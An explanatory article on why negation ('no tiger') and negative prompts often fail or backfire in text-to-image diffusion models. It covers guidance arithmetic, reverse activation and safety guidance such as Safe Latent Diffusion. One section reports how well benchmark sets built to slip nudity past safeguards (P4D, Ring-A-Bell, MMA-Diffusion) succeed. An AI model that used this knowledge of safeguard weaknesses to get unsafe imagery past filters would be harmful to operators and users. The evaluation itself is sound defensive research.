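Huang and colleagues also ran a more direct test, adding a prohibition to prompts that mentioned an object without asking for it. Some prompts make a comparison, such as "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", and others describe what a person imagines or remembers. The added sentence had the form "No tiger should appear in the image."

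| Prompts and generators | Object appears without the added sentence | Object appears with it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, GPT-Image-1.5 | 57% | 8% |
| Comparisons, five open-weight models | 54% | 66% |
| Imagined or remembered things, GPT-Image-1.5 | 89% | 14% |
| Imagined or remembered things, five open-weight models | 86% | 85% |

The same sentence worked very well in one generator and backfired in others. The open-weight results for comparisons come from modest samples, 256 images without the sentence and 581 with it, but the rate rose in all five models, by between 6 and 19 percentage points. The rate for imagined things had little room to rise. The first column also shows that a figure of speech can bring an unwanted object into a picture, even without the word "no".

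The researchers then measured attention inside three of the open-weight models, FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. They compared each negated prompt with a version that requested the object, for instance replacing "with no book in sight" with "with a book in sight". During image generation, the object's name received 79% to 85% as much attention under the negated prompt as under the request. Words such as "no" received only 46% to 73% as much attention as an ordinary word.

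A simple classifier could tell from the text encoders' vectors for the object's name whether the prompt requested or excluded the object, with at least 95% accuracy. As with the earlier classifiers, this shows only that some trace of the negation survives in the vectors. Qwen-Image provides stronger evidence, because its encoder is a language model that can answer questions. When the researchers asked it whether the excluded object would be visible in the picture, it correctly answered "no" for every negated prompt, though it also wrongly answered "no" for about a quarter of the prompts that requested the object. Yet Qwen-Image drew the excluded object in 64% of its pictures. For this generator, at least, most of the failure seems to come from how the image network uses the encoder's vectors.

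Laboratory test prompts may not resemble what people actually type, so Huang and colleagues also collected 62 negated prompts from public records of user requests. The excluded thing appeared in 28% of GPT-Image-1.5's pictures, 38% of Gemini's, 55% of Ideogram's and 67% to 72% of those from the open-weight models. A human check suggested that the automatic labels overcounted somewhat, and that the average across all eight generators was closer to 51% than 60%. Most of these prompts exclude a feature of the subject, as in "no nose" or "without laces". A generator would probably draw a nose on a face even if the prompt didn't mention one, and the study had no control for these prompts, so the results show under-suppression in everyday use but not how much of it is backfire.

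### Why the closed generators do better

Easier prompts don't explain the advantage of GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image. When Gautam and colleagues tested the open-weight models on the same pairs as the closed ones, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 against an open-weight average of 0.027, and Gemini had a similar lead. Midjourney v7, also closed, did no better than the open-weight models on those pairs.

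Prompt rewriting could account for much of the closed generators' advantage. The closed generators that Huang and colleagues tested all rewrite the user's prompt before drawing, while the open-weight models received it unchanged. Ideogram reveals its rewritten prompts, so the researchers could give them to the open-weight models. With those prompts, the share of pictures containing the excluded object fell from 34–64% to 7–11%, about the same as for Ideogram's own generator.

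They did so because Ideogram's rewriter had deleted the object's name from 95% of the negated prompts. Qwen-Image's official rewriter instead kept an explicit exclusion, such as "no keyboard is present", in 98% of them. Its versions lowered the rate in four open-weight models but raised it from 64% to 81% in Qwen-Image itself. Across both rewriters, prompts that no longer named the object never produced it, and prompts that still excluded it by name produced it 35% of the time. (These last two figures leave out eight prompts whose object belongs in the scene, such as a keyboard beside a laptop.)

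OpenAI and Google don't reveal their rewritten prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-Image-1.5 can follow "no tiger" or receives a prompt with the word "tiger" already removed. The difference may not matter to someone using the product, but it matters a great deal to a company that builds its own service on an open-weight model and expects the same instruction to work there.

Common automatic scores can also hide the problem from developers. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of pictures from the same prompt and generator, one with the excluded object and one without. On negated prompts, CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its text, rated the picture with the excluded object higher in 75% of the pairs. PickScore, which predicts human preferences, did so in 72%. A developer who used either score to choose between two versions of a model could easily pick the one that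 ignores negation more. VQAScore, which turns the prompt into a question for a vision-language model, rated the wrong picture higher in only 5%.

Some newer closed generators do well on the negation checks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. On long English prompts, the model they list as GPT-4o-1.5 passed 94% of these checks and Google's Nano Banana Pro passed 90%, compared with 57% for DALL-E 3. Seedream-4.5, also closed, passed only 75% despite a high overall score. The benchmark has no control prompts that leave the excluded thing unmentioned, so the pass rates include images that would have lacked it anyway. Even newer models follow prompts better in general. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional raters gave GPT Image 2 an average of 8.96 out of 10 for matching the prompt, against 7.64 for GPT Image 1.5. None of the negation studies includes GPT Image 2 or GPT-Image-2.5, which appears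 in *GenOlympiad* (2026). Performance on negation tracks general skill only loosely, so a better overall rating is only weak evidence that these models leave out what they should.

### From horses to nudity

None of these studies tested whether "no nudity" or "no blood" works, so they provide evidence about unsafe content only by analogy. Gautam and colleagues released only harmless negations, Elfatairy and colleagues excluded people from their list of objects, and Huang and colleagues removed prompts that one of their sources had flagged as not safe for work.

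In open-weight models, naming a thing makes it more likely to appear even when the sentence excludes it. This should also hold for harmful content, since nothing in the experiments suggests that the effect depends on the thing being harmless. An open-weight generator that can draw nudity, and that receives the words "no nudity" unchanged, may draw it because of those words. In GPT-Image-1.5 an explicit exclusion usually worked, so the same words would more likely help or do nothing.

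The size of the effect doesn't carry over to nudity. Nudity is a way for a person already in the picture to look, so it is more like a color or a missing shoelace than a separate object such as a horse. Some developers also remove nudity from their training images or tune their models against it, so the word may be less likely to produce it. If the analogy holds, "no nudity" is most likely to backfire in prompts that didn't need it, such as one for an office meeting. That case resembles the horse in the bathroom, because the picture would almost certainly have been harmless without the warning. A prompt for a life-drawing class is closer to the bakery without bread, and the more likely failure is that the nudity stays.

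An increase of a few percentage points is harder to detect than a large one. About 20 images for each version of the prompt would usually be enough to detect an increase from 1% to 34%, or the smaller increases in the bathroom experiment. If nudity already appeared in 30% of images and the instruction to leave it out raised that to 35%, a study would need about 1,400 images for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, even with a detector that made no mistakes.

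## What happens when the unwanted thing goes in the negative prompt field

A negative prompt often works where "a desk without a lamp" fails, because the text encoder only has to recognize a lamp and the sampler subtracts it. When a negative prompt fails, the lamp usually stays in the picture, but under one unusual condition the negative prompt can add the named object to a picture that wouldn't otherwise have included it.

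### The arithmetic

A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the formula for classifier-free guidance. With p for the main prompt and n for the negative prompt, the rule becomes:

ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(z_t, p) − w · ε(z_t, n)

Here w is the guidance scale minus one, so a scale of 7.5 gives w = 6.5. At every step the sampler takes 7.5 times the prediction for the main prompt and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction for the negative prompt.

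This table gives invented values for how strongly each prediction pulls one corner of a picture towards containing a lamp.

| Situation | Main prompt's pull | Pull of the text in the negative field | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field is empty | 1.0 | 0 | +7.5 |
| "Lamp" pulls harder than the main prompt | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7.5 − 7.8 = −0.3 |
| "Lamp" pulls exactly as hard | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.5 − 6.5 = +1.0 |
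| "Lamp" attends to the wrong place | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 − 3.25 = +4.25 |
| The main prompt doesn't suggest a lamp | 0 | 1.2 | 0 − 7.8 = −7.8 |

A positive total moves that corner towards a lamp, and a negative total moves it away. In the second row, the lamp disappears. In the fourth row, it stays because "lamp" pulls mostly on another part of the picture, where there is nothing to cancel. An equal pull isn't quite enough either, because it removes the amplification that guidance added but leaves the main prompt's original pull of 1.0. For the total to fall below zero, the negative prompt has to pull more than about 1.15 times as hard as the main prompt in the same place.

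In the last row there is no lamp to remove, yet the sampler still pushes hard away from one.

People sometimes type "no lamp" in the negative prompt field. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) includes instructions to write "blur" rather than "no blur" in negative prompts. With CLIP the mistake probably does little harm, since CLIP gives "no lamp" nearly the same vector as "lamp". An encoder that captured the negation would do worse, because the sampler would then push the picture away from having no lamp.

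### Why it takes effect late

Ban and colleagues studied when negative prompts take effect in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 steps per image. In an image of a woman, the model linked the word "glasses" to her head within four steps when the word was in the main prompt, but not until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt.

They trace this delay to the formula. At each step the network makes its two predictions separately from the same noisy grid, and the formula combines them only in the subtraction. The prediction for "glasses" doesn't use the words "a woman", so it can't locate her face until the face begins to appear in the grid. Adjectives are delayed in the same way. The prediction for "rusty" in a negative prompt located a coin only after the coin had formed.

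To measure the delay, the researchers divided the attention on the negative word by the attention on the most closely related word in the main prompt, such as "woman" for "glasses". They averaged this ratio over ten seeds for ten prompt pairs. For nouns, the ratio started near 1, peaked around step 5 and then fell. They attribute the fall to the object disappearing, which leaves nothing to attend to. For adjectives such as "ugly", the ratio started below 1 and leveled off around step 10. Attention shows where a word enters the picture but doesn't measure how much the word changes the picture there. The step numbers apply to one model run with a fixed number of steps.

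Ban and colleagues propose that deletion works by cancellation. The negative prompt's prediction contains the unwanted object, and if the main prompt's prediction has it in the same place, the subtraction removes both. In one successful example, the negative prompt's attention reached the spot where a potted plant would have appeared between steps 4 and 7. In a failed example, it didn't reach the right corner until step 8, when the plant was nearly complete, and only fine details changed. This explanation fits the difference between the second and fourth rows of the table, but it is based on only a handful of images.

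*Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar delay in video generation but explains it differently. The researchers used negative prompts to keep physically impossible events out of videos. For a prompt about vapor meeting cold glass, the negative prompt described droplets that cover the glass instantly. In the first steps the grid is almost pure noise, so the two predictions barely differ and the subtraction does little. By the time they differ more, the main prompt has already set the layout, and both predictions start from it. Hao and colleagues derive this explanation mainly from the formula. They support it indirectly by showing that videos were more plausible with a method that keeps the correction at full size from the first step and gives the negative prompt its own grid.

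Hao and colleagues think a negative prompt hardly matters in the early steps, while Ban and colleagues find that it can disturb the whole background. The type of prompt may explain the disagreement. Instant droplets and gradual droplets are almost the same scene, so their predictions start out close together. "The Eiffel Tower", used against "a couple walking along the river", describes a different scene, so the predictions differ from the start.

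### Reverse activation

In a few of their examples, Ban and colleagues found that a negative prompt caused the object it named to appear. They call this reverse activation. It depends on when the negative prompt is on:

- With no negative prompt, the picture contained no glasses.
- With "glasses" as the negative prompt for the first three steps only, the finished picture contained glasses.
- With the negative prompt left on much longer or to the end, the picture again contained none.

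So the object appears when the negative prompt is applied early and then removed. Ban and colleagues describe the same effect on their project page when the negative prompt is removed "after several steps". In those images, the negative prompt did backfire. But an ordinary negative prompt stays on for every step, and in these examples that kept the object out.

Their explanation combines an inducing effect and a momentum effect. In the inducing effect, the main prompt doesn't suggest the object, so the negative prompt pushes the picture a long way from it, as in the last row of the table. The result no longer looks like a natural image. Subtracting a tower from an empty sky also leaves a tower-shaped mark, and the network has learned to turn such marks into real towers. The prediction for the main prompt therefore begins to pull towards the object. In the momentum effect, predictions change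 little from one step to the next, so this pull continues after the negative prompt is removed.

The same formula, with more invented pulls, shows why the withdrawal matters:

| Stage | Main prompt's pull | Pull of the text in the negative field | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt at any step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative prompt on, first step | 0 | 1.2 | −7.8 |
| Negative prompt on, a few steps later | 0.8 | 1.2 | 6.0 − 7.8 = −1.8 |
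| Negative prompt withdrawn, field now empty | 0.8 | 0.3 | 6.0 − 1.95 = +4.05 |

In the third row, the main prompt pulls the image towards glasses, but the negative prompt outweighs that pull. Once the negative prompt is gone, guidance amplifies the pull and the glasses appear.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the explanation suggests. To test the inducing effect, the researchers used five prompt pairs with ten seeds each. They measured how much of the main prompt's prediction pointed in the same direction as the negative prompt's prediction, and found more overlap when the negative prompt was on. But both predictions are mostly estimates of the same noise, so the overlap can change for reasons unrelated to the object. For the momentum effect, they found that consecutive predictions had a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% during the first 25 steps. That would be true of almost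 any run because each step changes the grid only slightly, so it doesn't show that a half-formed object survives.

Reverse activation is therefore of little concern to someone who uses the negative prompt field in the normal way, but it matters more for tools that change the negative prompt during sampling. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* includes several sample schedules that do this. One, for a close-up of a plague doctor mask, leaves the field empty for the first three steps, which avoids the problem. Another starts with "extra people, cluttered" and replaces it at step 3 with "fused bodies, extra limbs", which removes "extra people" at the same point where Ban and colleagues saw glasses appear. Whether this adds people to the picture is untested, but keeping the words in for the remaining steps would be an easy precaution.

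### How often it removes the object

Ban and colleagues also ran a much larger test of ordinary removal. They took 1,000 captions from each of six collections, generated images with five seeds per caption, and used GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to list the objects it detected. Then they generated the images again with a negative prompt to remove those objects.

| When the negative prompt was on | Object removed, according to GPT-4V | Object removed, according to human raters |
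|---|---|---|
| All 30 steps | 63% | 80% |
| Steps 5 to 15 only | 54% | 65% |

The table's caption in the preprint almost certainly swaps the labels for these rates, which makes the short schedule look better. The same table gives the short schedule's removal rate as a share of the full schedule's, which averages 85% for GPT-4V. That matches 54.16 divided by 63.46, whereas the caption's labels would give 117%. The preprint also reports that the short schedule sometimes failed to remove an object that the full schedule removed.

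Negative prompts therefore worked in most cases, and leaving them on throughout worked best. But the short schedule better preserved the rest of the picture. Its image was judged closer to the original than the full schedule's in 83% of GPT-4V's comparisons and 88% of the human ones. The number of steps needed to remove an object also depended on when the negative prompt started. In one example, a negative prompt that started at the first step took about ten steps to remove the object, while one that started at the sixth took about four. Starting after step 11 didn't work.

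*Set You Straight* (2025), which retrains a generator to avoid chosen concepts, reports a similar trade-off. Reversing the guidance only in the middle and late steps steered the image away from a concept while preserving the image's structure, but reversing it too early damaged that structure. A designer who wants the same room without a plant should probably wait a few steps before applying the negative prompt. Someone trying to keep nudity out has more reason to apply it at every step, because preserving the original composition matters less.

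This test can't show how often negative prompts backfire, because every object tested was already in the original picture and could only stay or disappear. The removal rates may also be slightly too high, since any text in the negative field changes the picture and some objects would vanish by chance. A control with an unrelated negative prompt, such as "violin", would show how many do.

### One strength for every picture

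The value of w is usually the same at every step, whether the picture is full of lamps or has none. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* that a constant w can give very poor results or even "complete failure", because the right value depends on the current state of the picture.

A little probability theory shows how much it varies. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) writes the formula in an equivalent form that makes the correction visible:

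ε̂ = ε(z_t, p) + w · [ε(z_t, p) − ε(z_t, n)]

Let q be the probability, given the current noisy grid, that the finished picture will contain a lamp. Suppose we want exactly the pictures the main prompt would produce, except those with lamps.

1. The probability of a given grid leading to a picture without a lamp is its ordinary probability times (1 − q).
2. The sampler follows the slope of the logarithm of that product, so the correction it needs is the slope of log(1 − q).
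3. That slope equals −q / (1 − q) times the slope of log q.
4. The slope of log q corresponds to the difference between the prediction for the same scene with a lamp and the prediction for the scene in general.

If n describes the scene with a lamp in it, the correct w is therefore q / (1 − q). That is about 0.05 when a lamp is 5% likely, 1 when it is 50% likely, and 99 when it is 99% likely. The usual 6.5 is right only when the chance of a lamp is about 87%. The sampler pushes too hard below that and not hard enough above it. Early in generating a picture that was never going to contain a lamp, it pushes more than a hundred times too hard, and this is when reverse activation begins.

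Real systems depart from this ideal, because w has a second job. It also determines how closely the picture follows the main prompt, and people choose values like 6.5 for that reason. Koulischer and colleagues instead estimate, during sampling, the probability that the picture contains the unwanted thing, and adjust the strength to match. (Safety guidance adjusts its strength too, from one part of the picture to another.)

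### What the model treats as an opposite

Many people use the field to improve a picture by entering the opposite of what they want. Desai and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*, found that people are poor at guessing which words will help. For "an airplane standing on the runway", the obvious opposite is "flying", which helped with some seeds and failed with others. "A cat and a dog" has no obvious opposite, and the user in their example ended up entering "brown" and "ugly" after several attempts.

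They argue that a diffusion model and a person have different ideas of what an opposite is, and they devised a way to see the model's version. They leave the main prompt empty and put the user's prompt in the negative field:

ε̂ = ε(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε(z_t, ∅) − ε(z_t, p)]

This reverses the direction of ordinary guidance, so the sampler draws a picture that fits the prompt as little as possible while still looking like a picture. For a woman in a black dress on a red carpet with a ring on her finger, Stable Diffusion drew a white house with a garage and a front lawn. No person would call that the opposite of a woman on a red carpet, but when the researchers used a description of the house as the negative prompt, the woman's distorted hand and ring improved. Across their experiments, this method improved both CLIP scores and human ratings and did better than the standard lists of negative words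 that people share.

Their explanation is that guidance depends on the contrast between the two predictions. If the model gives nearly the same prediction for "standing on the runway" and "flying", subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing to guide the image. The predictions for a house and a woman differ strongly at every point in the picture.

They measured how well pictures matched the main prompt, not whether an excluded object stayed away. Still, their house example suggests why exclusion can have side effects. When someone enters "lamp" to get the same room without the lamp, the formula only moves the picture away from whatever the model associates with lamps. That may include the table under the lamp or the warm light in the room, and the formula doesn't specify what should replace them.

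### Newer generators

Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 process text and image together in the same attention layers, so results from Stable Diffusion 2 may not apply to them. Several studies have tested negative prompts on these newer models, but none repeats the experiment that showed reverse activation, in which the negative prompt is applied for a few steps and then removed.

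In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 200 prompts for which FLUX-dev often adds something nobody asked for, such as a bathtub when the prompt is "A bathroom". They tried several ways to remove these additions and showed the results to 111 people, who selected every image that fitted the prompt and lacked the unwanted thing.

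| Method | How often people selected its images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negative prompt | 36% |
| Normalized Attention Guidance | 46% |
| Generate normally, then remove the thing with Qwen-Image-Edit | 52% |
| Ko and colleagues' method | 71% |

Ordinary negative prompts failed both by leaving the bathtub in the image and by producing rooms that no longer looked like proper bathrooms. Ko and colleagues think the second problem arises because the two prompts have much in common. In an invented example, suppose the first number in a vector measures bathroom features and the second measures bathtub features. The main prompt is (1, 0), and "bathtub" is (0.8, 0.6) because bathtubs are usually in bathrooms. Subtracting "bathtub" from the main prompt leaves (0.2, −0.6), which removes most of the bathroom features along with the bathtub. Their method subtracts only the part of "bathtub" at right angles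 to the main prompt, which is (0, 0.6). This leaves (1, −0.6), with the bathroom features intact. They apply this inside the attention layers, starting at step 2 of 28.

They also tested having the negative prompt work from its own version of the image instead of sharing the main one. The correction then fell in the wrong places, and the pictures contained distortions shaped like a handbag and a lamppost. These are only two examples, but they suggest that a misplaced correction can leave a trace of an object's shape in a newer model's images too.

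Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025) come closest to a withdrawal test in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*. They wanted Stable Diffusion 3.5 to invent a "new type of pet" that resembled no real animal. After each step, a vision-language model named what the unfinished picture looked like, such as a cat, and the program added that word to the negative prompt. The words normally stayed there until the end. In a variant that dropped each word after one step, familiar designs came back. Prompts about pets tend to produce cats anyway, so the cat may have returned simply because the negative prompt no longer suppressed it, even though the result resembles reverse activation.

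A negative prompt should at least work better than writing "without" in the main prompt. Guo and Du (2026) tested both on Qwen-Image in *VSF*. They made the task deliberately hard by often excluding an essential part of the subject, such as the wheels of a bike. Qwen-Image left out the unwanted thing in 19% of images with a negative prompt and in 10% with "without" in the main prompt. They ran no control on Qwen-Image, so neither figure shows whether the instruction helped or backfired.

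### Models that draw in a few steps

To save time, many companies now distill their generators, which means they train a copy to make a picture in one to eight steps instead of the dozens the original needs. These copies, such as FLUX-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, normally run with guidance switched off. This sets w to 0 in the formula, so the second term disappears and anything typed in the negative field has no effect.

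Switching guidance back on seldom helps. When Guo and Du asked the four-step Turbo model for a Canadian winter landscape with "lake" as the negative prompt, the lake stayed and the trees took on garish colors. The distilled model has learned to produce a finished picture from a single prediction, so multiplying and subtracting predictions gives it grids unlike any it was trained on. The model also has few later steps to correct the errors.

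The delay that Ban and colleagues measured is a bigger problem for one-step models, because a negative prompt needs a partly formed object to cancel and these models make their only prediction from pure noise. The main prompt and the negative prompt each produce their own picture, with no reason for the objects to be in the same place. Guo and Du report, citing earlier work on one-step models, that the result can look like a mixture of the two prompts. If so, the negative prompt adds some of the content it was meant to exclude. Guo and Du do not say how often this happens.

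Researchers have therefore moved the subtraction from the sampler into the network's attention layers, where it can act before the picture is finished. *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024) introduced the first such method for one-step models. At each attention layer, it computes one output for the main prompt and another for the negative prompt, then subtracts a fixed fraction of the second from the first. Normalized Attention Guidance works similarly but limits the size of the change to protect image quality.

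Guo and Du's own method, Value Sign Flip, puts both prompts into the same attention layer. Since attention weights can't be negative, it reverses the sign of the vectors that the negative prompt contributes. A patch of the picture that begins to resemble a wheel gives more weight to the word "wheels", so more of that word's vector is subtracted there, while almost nothing is subtracted from a patch of sky. The strength of the negative prompt therefore varies from patch to patch, whereas ordinary guidance uses a single w for the whole picture.

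Without a negative prompt, the few-step model left out the unwanted part in 19.5% of images on the same hard task, partly because some main prompts hinted at its absence with words such as "empty". The table shows how much each method raised that rate and how often the images still showed the main subject.

| Method | Unwanted part absent | Main subject present |
|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 19.5% | 99% |
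| Normalized Attention Guidance, default settings | 22% | 99% |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, stronger settings | 32% | 97.5% |
| Subtracting a fixed fraction in attention | 38% | 97% |
| Value Sign Flip, gentler settings | 42% | 98% |
| Value Sign Flip, stronger settings | 54.5% | 87% |

All of these methods helped, so a few-step model can use a negative prompt if the subtraction happens inside the network. For comparison, an ordinary negative prompt in a 28-step model removed the unwanted part in 30% of images. The strongest setting was best at removing it but lost the main subject in about one image in eight.

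## What changes when guidance names unsafe content

A negative prompt protects only users who type one, whereas safety guidance lets the operator choose the list of unwanted things. It can also vary the strength of the subtraction across the picture. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues developed for Stable Diffusion, was the first widely used method of this kind and provides the main evidence that naming unsafe content can reduce it.

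### How Safe Latent Diffusion works

The standard list has 20 entries, including "nudity", "blood" and "weapons", and an operator can add or remove entries without retraining anything. At each step the sampler combines the predictions for the empty prompt, the user's prompt and the list as follows:

ε̂ = ε(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε(z_t, p) − ε(z_t, ∅) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z_t, u) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

Here p is the user's prompt, u is the unsafe list and γ is the safety term. The factor μ determines how much of the list's pull to subtract. The sampler computes it separately for every cell of the grid, from the difference d = ε(z_t, p) − ε(z_t, u):

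μ = min(1, a · |d|) if d < λ, and 0 otherwise

The original paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its text describes a capped scale, and Koulischer and colleagues restate the formula with "min". The multiplier a is so large that μ is usually 0 or 1. At a = 1,000, a difference of 0.001 is enough for full strength.

The table shows three invented cells with a = 1,000, a threshold λ of 0.01 and a guidance scale of 7.5. The prediction for the empty prompt is 0.10 in each cell.

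| User's prompt | Unsafe list | Difference d | Result without safety guidance | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 0.14 | 0.08 | +0.06 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | +0.02 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

In the top row, the prompt and the list both raise the value and the list raises it more, so the correction reverses the change. In the middle row, they move the value in opposite directions, and the sampler does not correct the cell. In the bottom row, both lower the value and the list lowers it more, but this makes the difference positive, so a weakness in the formula keeps the correction off. A higher threshold would turn it on for this cell.

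The method also has a warm-up, during which the sampler calculates the correction but doesn't apply it. This gives the layout time to form, so the correction changes less of the picture. The correction then stays available until the end of sampling, unlike the early, short-lived negative prompts that caused reverse activation.

Finally, the sampler keeps a running average of past corrections, called the momentum, and adds a share of it to each new correction. If a cell needs the same correction at every step and the share is 0.5, the total correction grows towards twice its original size. Momentum also builds up during the warm-up, so a picture that was moving towards unsafe content from the start gets a larger correction once the warm-up ends.

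Schramowski and colleagues recommend four settings:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Multiplier a | Threshold λ | Share of momentum added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but may leave nudity in an oil painting. In the paper's examples, the medium setting put a nude figure in a bikini, and the stronger settings added more clothing, such as a dress. The maximum setting uses a threshold of 1.0, which almost every cell passes, so it often changes a picture about as much as an ordinary negative prompt does.

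### Results on real users' prompts

The main test used the I2P prompts. The table gives the share of images that the detectors flagged.

| Category | Plain model | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 12% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Violence | 43% | 24% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| Shocking | 52% | 28% | 41% | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 16% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
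| All seven categories | 39% | 18% | 29% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

The negative prompt and every version of safety guidance reduced unsafe content in all seven categories. Each column covers about 47,000 images, so drops of this size can't be due to chance. The detectors flagged 9% of images at the maximum setting, but they flag harmless images at about the same rate, so the true figure may be much lower.

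Schramowski and colleagues' method, safety guidance, worked better than negative prompting only at its strong and maximum settings. Negative prompting clearly beat the weak setting and roughly matched the medium one, although they conclude that it works less well than safety guidance. They also prefer safety guidance because it changes the picture less.

Most of these prompts contain no open request for anything offensive, and a tool that scores text for toxicity flagged only 1.5% of them. So in most cases the system's wording for the unsafe content was more explicit than the user's, yet the content became rarer. The opposite happened with "no horse anywhere in the scene". As with a negative prompt, the text encoder only has to recognize "nudity".

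A second experiment used even more innocent prompts, each combining a country with the word "body", such as "Japanese body". The researchers generated 100 images for each of 50 prompts. Plain Stable Diffusion produced explicit nudity in 35% of all the images and in more than 75% of those for Japan. The strong setting reduced these figures to about 9% and 12%.

The method also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content out of its training images. The share of flagged images fell from 40% to 13% at the strong setting and to 10% at the maximum. But safety guidance depends on the network having learned the content it should avoid, which can be a problem in models trained to unlearn that content.

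Some prompts produce inappropriate images far more often than the average suggests. In a typical batch of 25 I2P prompts, 96% of the images plain Stable Diffusion generated from the worst prompt were inappropriate. At the maximum setting, the worst prompt's rate was still 60%, although false alarms inflate this figure.

Later work confirms that stronger settings remove more. *AEGIS* (2026) reports 252 detections of exposed body parts for plain Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 185, 160 and 80 with the weak, medium and strong settings. Retraining can now remove much more, and in *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) it reduced detections on I2P from 646 to 15.

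### Too weak for some prompts, too strong for others

An operator usually chooses one setting for all users, so the correction can be too weak to remove unsafe content for some prompts and strong enough to distort harmless pictures for others.

Safe Latent Diffusion does worse than a fixed negative prompt on test sets designed to get nudity past safeguards, the reverse of their ranking on I2P. On one such set, P4D, Choi and colleagues found nudity in 34% of images with the negative prompt, compared with 79% with Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting and 85% with no safeguard. Their negative prompt consisted of seven terms for nudity and sex, whereas Safe Latent Diffusion's standard list spreads the guidance across 20 concepts. This may explain part of the gap, if they tested Safe Latent Diffusion with that list. At milder settings, the warm-up may also hurt, since a prompt that strongly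 favours nudity can determine the layout before the correction starts.

Some results suggest that safety guidance can backfire. On five of six test sets, Choi and colleagues found slightly more nudity with the medium setting than with no safeguard. Kil and colleagues had found the same with the weak setting on two of four sets. By contrast, *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), which adds a control program to existing safeguards, reports clear reductions with Safe Latent Diffusion alone. The table compares the share of images with detected nudity before and after safety guidance.

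| Study | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Kil and colleagues, weak setting | 63.3% → 70.9% | 87.1% → 94.0% |
| Choi and colleagues, medium setting | 92.6% → 95.6% | 94.9% → 94.5% |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | 79.7% → 48.1% | 96.2% → 88.1% |

Choi and colleagues tested three versions of Ring-A-Bell, and the rate rose in all three, though the table shows only the first. Ring-A-Bell is small, so those rises could be chance. The rise on MMA-Diffusion couldn't be chance if Kil and colleagues used the usual 1,000 prompts, but the rate didn't rise on MMA-Diffusion in either of the other studies. Mild settings may therefore backfire slightly, but this is unconfirmed, and it would affect prompts that already produce nudity most of the time.

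The other failure affects people who asked for nothing unsafe. Koulischer and colleagues tested it with negative prompts unrelated to the picture. They asked Stable Diffusion 2 for a medieval feast, with "kids playing football" as the negative prompt. There were no footballers to remove, but the guests disappeared, probably because steering the image away from "kids" also steered it away from people in general.

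Koulischer and colleagues trace this problem to the direction of the subtraction. The difference between the predictions for "nudity" and for the empty prompt shows which change would make nudity more likely. In a picture that already clearly shows nudity, no change would make it much more likely, so the pull is weak. In a picture of a landscape, the pull can be strong because the picture would have to change a lot to show nudity. A fixed negative prompt reverses this pull, so it can push hardest where there is nothing to remove. The researchers demonstrate this with simple one- and two-dimensional examples and warn that real images may behave differently.

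Safe Latent Diffusion caused a modest measured loss of quality in harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. On ordinary captions, FID rose from 14.43 for the plain model to 15.81 at the weak setting and 18.76 at the maximum. In a user study, people rated the guided images as equal or better in quality 62% to 64% of the time. The researchers read this as a slight preference for safety guidance, but the figure includes ties, and people preferred the plain image in more than a third of comparisons.

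### Scaling the push by a probability

Dynamic Negative Guidance, the method that Koulischer and colleagues propose, tries to solve both problems by using the ideal strength for a negative prompt, q / (1 − q), where q is the probability that the finished picture will contain the unwanted thing. With n as the unwanted text and g as a base strength, the rule is:

ε̂ = ε(z_t, p) − g · q / (1 − q) · [ε(z_t, n) − ε(z_t, p)]

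The program starts with a low guess for q, often 0.01, and updates it after every step. The predictions for p and n each imply a forecast of the next grid. The program measures the squared distance from the actual grid to both forecasts, D_p and D_n:

log q_new = log q_old + r · (D_p − D_n) / (2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise at that step and r is a damping factor, usually 0.2 or 0.3. If the grid lands closer to the forecast for the unwanted text, q rises. The researchers also add a small offset so q rises when the two forecasts are nearly the same, and keep q between fixed limits.

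They need those limits because q / (1 − q) rises steeply as q approaches 1. It is 9 when q is 0.90, 99 when q is 0.99 and 999 when q is 0.999. If the true probability is 0.99 and the program estimates 0.999, an error of less than one percentage point makes the push about ten times as strong as it should be.

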